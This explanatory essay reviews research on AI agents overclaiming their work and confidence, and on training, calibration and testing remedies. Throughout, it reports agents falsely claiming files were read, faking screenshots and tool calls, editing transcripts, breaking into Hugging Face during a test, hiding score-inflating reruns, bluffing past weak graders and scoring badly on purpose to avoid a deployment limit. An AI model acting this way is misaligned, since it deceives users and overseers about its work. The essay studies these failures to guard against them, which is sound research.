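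Delegation would still benefit a user, since the share of all reviews that were misleading fell from 46% to about 31%. The improvement came from more complete work, not more honest reports about incomplete work. One possible reason is that the main agent relies largely on a subagent's report to know what the subagent did. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims to the user without checking them.

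### An AI judge and a demanding test

Software determined which files each agent had opened, but an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided what each final report claimed, using the report and the list of unopened files. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. When verdicts differed, it was usually over whether the report had claimed full coverage or just not mentioned the gap. Both count as misleading, so this distinction doesn't affect the 80.4% figure.

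These repeated judgements show that the judge is consistent, but not that it is right. If Opus 4.8 tends to mistake a vague sentence for a claim of completeness, it will probably do so all eight times. Readers can at least check the verdicts against the published examples. The worst examples, such as the claim to have read 240 proofs after opening one, leave little room for interpretation.

The choice of tasks is a bigger reason for caution. Simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so Smyth and colleagues made theirs large and spread the evidence across many files. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model or its developer look worse. An agent that reviews three short files will probably report its work accurately far more often than these figures suggest.

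False reports occur in ordinary use, though. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues that examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour in that study. Because this is a share of episodes, not sessions, a user can't infer from it how often to expect a false report.

### Faked evidence and altered transcripts

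METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has collected more serious cases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that the participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, use internally. A summary of the findings, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived their operators, or both. One agent created a fake screenshot. On METR's hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating.

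We can't tell from the 44 incidents how common such behaviour is. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that they came from public documents such as system cards, from companies' private reports and from METR's own tests. The 16% is a rate, but it measures cheating, which an agent can admit to afterwards. METR scores deception separately, counting behaviour such as lying to users, erasing evidence and discouraging people from investigating a falsehood.

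Agents may also tamper with the transcript. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to alter them. Smyth and colleagues, citing METR's investigation, report that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A transcript is therefore good evidence only if the agent can't write to it except by actually using its tools. For the power link, the engineer should have the meter send its readings to a log that the controller can't edit.

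### A research result made of reruns

Completeness is harder to judge in a research report than in a file review, and a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. The method had to beat a strong existing baseline. The agents had no internet access, and neither model had seen the paper that Epoch used for comparison. In that paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

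Fable's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that came from violating the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Both agents had struggled to make progress and had then repeated nearly identical training runs, but their write-ups gave a better impression. Scores vary by chance from one run to the next, so an agent that repeats a run often enough will eventually get a high one. For example, if a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the baseline. A controller could make the power link look better in the same way, by measuring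 the power ten times and reporting only the highest reading.

The transcripts show that both agents recognised the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable described their purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both agents also described their methods at length, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the write-ups would mislead a reader in any of these cases.

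Newer models did not report their work more openly. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the agent had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments and presented as its main innovation a different change that contributed little to its score.

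InnovationEval has so far used only one target method, so the 15% and 35% figures could be quite different with another. The evidence about the write-ups is firmer, because Owen and Bye could compare each one with the agent's transcript.

### Papers that the agents' own reviewers rejected

Another experiment found much less exaggeration. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished research papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas of language models. The other was how to detect when the kind of data given to a model that analyses tables has changed. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow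 evaluation. On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had also arranged their own reviews, in which a subagent that could see only the finished paper and a conference review form judged each draft. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. For the paper on personas, both the expert and the subagent objected that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it tested. For the other paper, both pointed out that a few failed attempts couldn't show that no detector would work.

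The subagent was worse at judging how serious these faults were. It mostly returned a "weak reject" and listed fatal problems alongside many minor ones. The agents treated them all alike, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also relied too heavily on a lenient outside reviewing program that had recommended accepting early drafts, and they cited its verdict in their final reports.

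Correctly rejecting these two papers doesn't yet show that models can review research reliably, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues had no agent-written papers that deserved acceptance, so they couldn't test whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones.

The agents were honest about their results in ways that the InnovationEval agents were not. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents started with more impressive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. When they first submitted their papers, they reported that their own reviewer still rated the work a weak reject.

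Subagents misrepresented or made up results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five, and none reached the final papers. This is encouraging compared with the unchecked claims that Opus 5 can pass on, but five cases are too few to show how often such checks would work.

The choice of model can't fully explain the difference from InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The same model had left its reruns out of its InnovationEval write-up and misled users in 95% of its incomplete file reviews.

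The tasks may explain part of this. In InnovationEval, agents had to improve a score, which an agent can do by repeating runs until it gets lucky. An agent writing a paper has no such score to raise and can report a negative result as a finding. Kirgis and colleagues also used a narrow definition of cheating, and some of their collaborators thought the agents' habit of settling early for a negative result came close to cheating. Chance could also explain part of it, because there were so few runs.

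Kapoor and Narayanan, two members of the team, write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs to find this out. Few customers would spend that long checking a report. Software can do it for them only when the claim is simple enough to compare with the log automatically, as in the file reviews.

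## How training produces overconfident claims and how it can correct them

Few customers can check every report against a log, so it would help if developers trained models to make fewer false claims. But the usual ways of scoring a model during training often lead it to make more.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors to both stages of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so in the first stage a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model will probably make up at least a fifth of birthdays after this stage.

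Developers could use the second stage to teach the model to say "I don't know", but the scoring usually discourages it. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader to mark answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer with invented facts.

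Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. The instructions state a confidence threshold, t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, while "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score from answering is then:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 75% it expects exactly zero, and at 60% it expects to lose 0.6 points, so it should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.)

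The penalty can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table below give the points each model would score on 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Points with no penalty | Points with a penalty of 3 |
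|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it was wrong almost three times as often as the other model. The last column is a little unfair to both models, because nobody had told them that wrong answers would be penalised. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. They also want the main benchmarks to include the penalty, because one more specialised test of made-up answers would have little effect when so many other tests reward guessing.

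The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model would do if it maximised its score. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence how developers train their models, but they don't test this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Penalizing failure also doesn't give a model an accurate estimate of its chance of success. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested lost money on every programming contract they failed, but they still accepted too many because they overestimated how likely they were to succeed.

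Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) provide more direct evidence that scoring only for correctness leaves a model overconfident. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

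The share of correct answers rose from 40% to 63%, but the model's stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error was 0.37, the same as for a model that always claims 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The reward did not depend on the model's stated confidence, so nothing in the training corrected the overconfidence.

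### Raters who like a yes

Human ratings can also encourage overconfident claims. An engineer who hopes to remove a cable may prefer "I can reach 20 metres" to "I would have to measure the coils first". If raters share her preference, training on their ratings will make the first answer more common, whether or not it is true.

There is good evidence that ratings can make models too agreeable. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) acknowledges that this happens when the preference signal is too strong. In the best-known case, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames training on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but it is an angry opinion piece, not an investigation.

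The evidence that ratings make models overrate their own abilities is more mixed. Damani and colleagues cite studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. But they also cite a 2023 study of models trained on human preferences, in which the confidence the models stated in words was better calibrated than the probabilities they gave to their answers. Kalai and colleagues note that training on human preferences has reduced some false claims, such as conspiracy theories. So the engineer has more reason to worry about a leading question ("You can reach 20 metres, can't you?") than to assume that ratings have inflated every forecast the controller makes.

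### Paying for claims that nobody checks

An automatic grader can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI blamed such graders for o3's invented actions and later reproduced the problem on purpose. It trained a model to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. The trained model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whatever its real length. The judge's scores rose while the trained model's accuracy fell.

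*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when a reward will have this effect. In one of its tasks, a small model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. If it answers "correct", it gets the reward without any check, because tests can't prove that a function is correct. The model can therefore always get the reward for a buggy function by calling it correct.

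Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a bug report that passes the check, and p the chance that the model's report passes. On a buggy function, honesty pays better when:

p × r > b

Before the reinforcement learning, one of the models gave a valid failing input in 73.5% of its bug reports. If a valid bug report and a bluff each scored 1 point, an honest report would average 0.735 points and a bluff would score 1. To make honesty the better choice, a valid bug report would have to be worth at least 1.36 times as much as a bluff.

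This rule predicted the results well in the seven set-ups the researchers tested, including code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No training run ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time when the reward favoured honesty at the start, but many did when it favoured bluffing. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because the model got better at supplying evidence, and the reward came to favour honesty. To confirm that explanation, the researchers replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate as the check had at the start. Getting better at finding evidence then no longer increased the reward, and every lottery run below the threshold ended in bluffing.

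Rewarding honest bug reports too heavily led the two code models to report bugs that weren't there. When an honest report was worth three times as much as a bluff on average, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. Rewarding "I don't know" carries a similar risk. One model answered 70% of school mathematics problems correctly, so if "I don't know" earned more than 70% of the points for a right answer, the model would score higher on average by saying it every time. The penalty rule can have the same effect if the threshold is too high. At a threshold of 75%, this model would lose an average of 0.2 points per problem by answering everything, so it would do better to answer nothing unless it could tell which of its answers were likely to be right.

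The model still had the information when it bluffed. Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the activations of this model, which solved logic puzzles. After the model had learned to bluff, the classifier could still identify the right verdict from its activations.

This is the best causal evidence for any of the three pressures, because honesty rose or fell when the researchers changed the reward. But they used small models and made the reward faulty on purpose, so the results don't show how much of a commercial model's overclaiming comes from weak graders. A developer who rewarded the controller for reporting a working link, without measuring the received power, would likewise reward false reports.

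### Rewarding an honest probability

The penalty rule only asks a model to decide whether to answer. Damani and colleagues also had theirs state a confidence, q, and subtracted the Brier score from its reward. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model's expected score is 0.36 points if it states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90%, and 0.20 if it states 100%. The penalty is the same for understating the probability by an equal amount, so stating 30% also gives 0.27.

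The other term, p², rises with the chance of being right, so the model still scores best by giving its most probable answer. If the reward were the Brier term alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, would bring this problem back even if a correct answer still earned a point. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average about −0.07 points if it answered and stated its confidence honestly, but would score zero if it gave a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

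Damani and colleagues compared the original model with two trained versions. "Error" in the table is the calibration error.

| Reward | Trained task: correct | Error | AUROC | Six other tasks: correct | Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

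The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Instructions alone reduced the error far less. When the researchers told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, it fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

On the six other tasks, the model's error was 0.21, about half the original model's but seven times as large as on the trained task. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar tasks is often still high, and that the model may give high confidence to several answers that contradict each other. The model still ranked its answers almost as well on the six other tasks as on the trained one, so an operator with a record of its results could correct some of the error.

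The exact form of the reward matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a different Brier-based reward, which a model with 3 billion parameters learned to exploit by giving up on questions where it could have made an educated guess. On one example question, it gave up in six of eight responses. The sample was hand-picked, so it shows how the exploit works but not how often it happens.

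### Scoring an agent by how the job ends

A single answer can be marked immediately, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Ashutosh Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, which found that untrained agents recognise hard tasks better than bad attempts, also tries to train agents to predict failure. At every step, the agent states how likely it is to eventually succeed. The training procedure then scores each statement against the final result, usually with the Brier score. For the power link, it would score every estimate the controller gave while tuning by whether the receiver finally got its power.

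Hathidara first trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on recorded attempts in three simulated environments. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 in text adventures, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in an online shop. Steps in the most confident tenth came from successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step. Six ways of scoring the confidence gave similar results in the shop, so the choice of score seems to matter less than including one.

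Simple cues can account for part of the improvement. Long attempts are often failing ones, so a model could score well by lowering its confidence with each step. A formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in the three environments, beating the trained agent in two of them. After Hathidara controlled for both cues, the trained agent still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent scored close to chance, so the trained agent had learned something beyond these two cues.

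In a second experiment, the agent trained on its own live attempts at the household tasks. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it succeeded as often as before. From its first step, it could recognise tasks that it would probably fail. It was still much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An operator could use such an agent's confidence to decide which jobs to give it, but should be more cautious about using it to decide when to stop a job.

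### A separate reward for admitting faults

A well-calibrated agent could still skip half the files and hide it. OpenAI's confessions are meant to address this kind of concealment. After a model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to report on that answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model then scores the report only for honesty and completeness.

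This score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on the task keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets an additional reward for admitting it. Developers can therefore expect the method to reveal cheating but not to stop it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average across the tests, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of its answers, and about 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

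In the experiment with the judge that couldn't count, the model's confessions became more accurate as training went on, until it admitted nearly every failure to follow the word counts. This result is more surprising because the same weak judge scored the confessions, so the model could in principle have learned to fool it there too.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training can favor honest confessions even when it favors cheating on the task, because telling the truth is easy. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests on a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how, and the judge can easily verify the admission. Even if a false denial would also fool the judge half the time, confessing earns more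 reward on average as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time.

The same follow-up reports that a newer training run made the model much more likely to state clearly when it had broken an instruction. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, since it already rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to score badly on purpose because its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

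Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning, though some of those tests looked for the influence of a hint, and using a hint isn't a fault to confess. They also note a more basic limit, which is that a model may answer honestly about the instructions on its list and leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

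A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* raises a stronger objection. A judge can easily verify "I cheated, and here is how", but it would have to check the original work to verify "this is fine". If models get better at predicting which denials they can get away with, honesty may lose its advantage. OpenAI's results don't rule this out, because they come from one early model and limited training. Smyth and colleagues found many false claims in agents' file reviews, but they assessed only the agents' ordinary reports, so their results don't show whether asking for a confession would have exposed the unread files.

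Confessions would help the engineer with only some of the controller's false reports. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess came from confusion, for example when the model hadn't noticed its own mistake. The controller could admit that it claimed twenty power readings after taking twelve, but it wouldn't confess to a false claim that the link would work at 20 metres if it sincerely believed that claim.

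### What a trained sense of confidence follows

Calibration training is therefore the more relevant remedy for the claim about 20 metres, if it still works so far from anything the controller has practised. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that trained estimates became poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, and a more recent study suggests a reason.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten fairly small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, a model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers read this prediction from a small component added at the end of the network, not from the model's words. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation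 with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the predictions had a 0.73 correlation with accuracy on topics held out of training.

The researchers then checked whether the predictions tracked accuracy or only consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one option over the others. Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the rest. Its consistency is 0.88 on their scale from 0 to 1, whichever option is right. Its accuracy on that question is 97% if the favoured option is right, but 1% if another is.

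On arithmetic, one Qwen model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical questions, they correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81), and the model was often highly confident on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. The held-back arithmetic problems closely resembled the ones in training, while the held-back medical questions came from different specialties than the training questions, such as ophthalmology. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also switched from following accuracy to following consistency when the models answered science or medical questions. Across all the questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency.

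Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two things. One was how well they do on particular subjects, which an outside observer could also learn from their results. This knowledge didn't carry over to other subjects. The other was how to detect how settled their own answer was. This carried over easily because the signal exists for any question, but a false answer can be as settled as a true one.

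*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness. The researchers asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three more answers to each. Together the models made 17 mistakes, and for six of these, all three extra answers agreed with the mistake. The sample is tiny, but it shows that repeating a question can make a misconception look well supported.

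The models in the study by Yax and colleagues answered without reasoning first, and larger models or models that can work through a calculation might do better. But the study's main result fits the much higher calibration error that Damani and colleagues measured on unfamiliar tasks, and both results suggest caution about a physical effect that nobody has yet produced.

If the controller had been trained like these models, its confidence about 20 metres would mostly reflect how consistently it gives that answer. If it assumed in every calculation that the coils have a quality factor of 1,000,000, it would get much the same answer each time and state high confidence, although the real coils have a quality factor of about 1,000. Low confidence would be more informative, because if the controller gave a different maximum range each time the engineer asked, most of those answers would have to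 be wrong.

The developer could make the controller's confidence more reliable by training it on the results of real attempts. This might work very well at 2 metres, where each attempt is quick and cheap, and would probably still help at 3 or 4 metres. Training it for 20 metres would require someone to set up the link at that distance and measure the power, and the engineer could then use that measurement instead of the controller's prediction.

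## How to test a system's account of what it can do

A measurement at 20 metres is informative only if a false claim would fail it, so the engineer has to define failure before anyone switches on the link. A forecast of at least 5 watts at the standard receiver in eight of ten runs, with the installed coils and an hour of tuning, covers most of that definition. The forecast still needs a limit on input power and a specified point at which to measure that power, because the link that Kurs and colleagues built was far less efficient when measured from the wall socket than from the source coil.

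At the claimed 40%, 12.5 watts entering the transmitter coil would be enough, so a limit of 15 watts there allows for some meter error. She should also set the number of runs in advance, because if the controller could keep trying until eight of its last ten runs had worked, even a poor link would eventually pass.

### Running the test on the power link

| Step | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| Write down the claim, the conditions and the pass mark | Counting a weak result as a success afterwards |
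| Measure input and output with meters the controller can't reach | False or selective readings from the controller |
| Switch the link on and off in a hidden random order | Power from other sources, slow drift and hopeful readings |
| Repeat the test at several distances | Power that arrives by another route, and meters too insensitive to detect a working link |
| Account for all the energy | A misread meter or an unnoticed power supply |
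| Have another team repeat it with its own equipment | Faults in the first team's equipment or methods |

Many ordinary meters misread alternating current at 200 kHz, and their leads can pick up the transmitter's signal. A good independent check is to connect the receiver's output to a resistor in an insulated flask of water and measure how much the water warms. Five watts for ten minutes supplies 3,000 joules, enough to warm 100 grams of water by about 7 °C, while a milliwatt would warm it by about a thousandth of a degree. The controller should have no connection to the thermometer, and a person should write down the readings.

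To hide whether the link is on, the engineer can let the controller run as usual and add a relay that the controller can't operate. The relay sends power either to the transmitter coil or to a resistor that draws the same amount, so the equipment sounds the same either way. A random number generator chooses the order, because the person reading the thermometer would soon notice simple alternation. That person sees the order only after recording every result. Ten "on" runs and ten "off" runs can be arranged in 184,756 ways, so a guesser is very unlikely to get every run right.

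Turning the transmitter on and off can't show whether the meter is picking up stray signals, since those signals also stop when the transmitter is off. To check for them, the engineer needs a few runs with the transmitter on and the receiver's coil disconnected, where any power the meter still shows is a false reading.

Testing at 2 metres shows whether the equipment can detect a link known to work. With 12.5 watts entering the transmitter coil, the calculation for these coils predicts 5 watts at the receiver at 2 metres, about 0.2 watts at 4 metres and 14 millionths of a watt at 20 metres. If the receiver gets 5 watts at every distance, the engineer should look for a cable or metal pipe carrying the power.

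She can also check where the rest of the energy goes. If 12.5 watts enter the link and 5 reach the load, the other 7.5 must be lost along the way, mostly as heat in the coils. If the transmitter coil alone gives off 12.4 watts of heat, no more than 0.1 watts can have crossed the gap, whatever the output meter shows.

### How many successes are enough

One genuine success at 20 metres would show that the effect exists. Before the engineer removes a cable, though, she needs to know how often the link fails. Suppose it works in all of n runs. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

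(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 runs without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%. After 300 runs, the limit is about 1%. The 95% confidence means that a link with a higher failure rate would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The probability that the link is this reliable also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

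A single failure in 30 runs raises the limit from about 10% to about 15%. Small tests can mislead in both directions. A link that works half the time has about a 5% chance of passing the eight-out-of-ten test, and one that works 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble ordinary use. If the controller tunes the link once and the engineer then measures it 300 times on a dry afternoon, she learns a lot about that tuning but very little about how the link will work next month. It would be better for the controller to tune the link from scratch for each run, on different days.

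### Turning stated confidence into a probability

Testing every job this thoroughly would be too expensive. For routine jobs, the engineer can use the controller's stated confidence without believing it. She treats the figure as a score, like a mark in an entrance exam, and looks up how often jobs with that score have succeeded. Suppose the controller has made 200 forecasts for jobs at up to 4 metres:

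| Stated confidence | Forecasts | Successes | Engineer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 70% to 89% | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| Below 70% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

When the controller next gives a 95% forecast for a similar job, she should expect a 75% chance of success. With only 80 forecasts in that group, the true figure could easily be from about 65% to 83%. Estimates from smaller groups are even less certain. If four out of four jobs have worked, a common correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 5/6, or 83%, instead of 100%.

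The conversion can change her decisions. Suppose a success earns $1 and a failure costs $2. A job is then worth taking only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. If she had believed the stated figures, she would have accepted every job in the top two groups and lost $15. With the converted figures, she would have accepted only the top group and made $20. This works only because the controller's confidence tends to be higher on jobs it completes than on jobs it fails.

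Reading a stated 95% as 75% fails on unfamiliar jobs, because the 75% depends on the mix of jobs as well as on the controller. Suppose 60 of the 80 high-confidence forecasts were for 2 metres and all came true, while the other 20 were for 4 metres and all were wrong. A stated 95% then means near-certain success at 2 metres and near-certain failure at 4. The record has no forecasts for 20 metres, and another thousand at 2 metres wouldn't show what a stated 95% means at that distance.

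*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied widely even between prediction tasks built from the same dataset, so it recommends validating a model on each specific task instead of assuming that it is good at a subject. Asking models to rate their skill from a task description was a comparatively unreliable way to predict success. On individual cases, however, the models' predictions were often useful for deciding when to abstain, though poorly calibrated.

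### Do outsiders predict better?

An engineer could ignore the controller's confidence and train a separate program to predict its successes. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a language model on the records of many models to predict whether their answers were correct. This model predicted the others' success as well as its own. It also did better than models trained to predict only their own correctness, and better than the stated confidence of much larger models.

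Predicting what a model will answer is different from predicting whether the answer is right, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the study by Binder and colleagues, in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model could. The same questions also tend to be hard for different models, so the records of many models may contain more useful information about a question than one model's assessment of itself.

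In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predict whether an AI system will succeed at a task from what the task requires. They wrote rubrics that rate 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding what other people believe, from level 0 to 5 or more. For example, a question about what follows from "all A are B, some B are C" and similar statements might be level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for understanding what other people believe. They used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

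The researchers then measured the level that each of 15 language models could handle on each scale. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. A simple statistical program learned to predict each model's chance of success from a question's demands. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a program that used numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with a Llama model trained to predict success. The table gives their average AUROC scores.

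| Questions to predict | Task demands | Trained Llama model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand-based program was also well calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Its advantage was greatest on unfamiliar material, where a record of past confidence is least useful, but its predictions still got worse there, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the decline to having too few very hard questions. That shortage may be a bigger problem for the much stronger models released since.

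*Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Other researchers have begun to reuse its scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), for example, uses the demand levels to train programs that estimate, before a model answers, how likely it is to fail.

Outside predictors have therefore been more accurate than models' own confidence on questions with checkable answers. This evidence comes mainly from *Generalized Correctness Models*, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare their program with the models' own confidence. Their scales also don't cover robotics or other physical work. For the power link, the best outside predictor is the engineer's calculation of efficiency, in which the demands are distance and coil size.

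### Robots that ask for help

A system can ask a person for help instead of acting or declining. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. A language model rates several possible next actions, and the robot asks for help if more than one is plausible. Past cases determine how high a rating must be to count as plausible.

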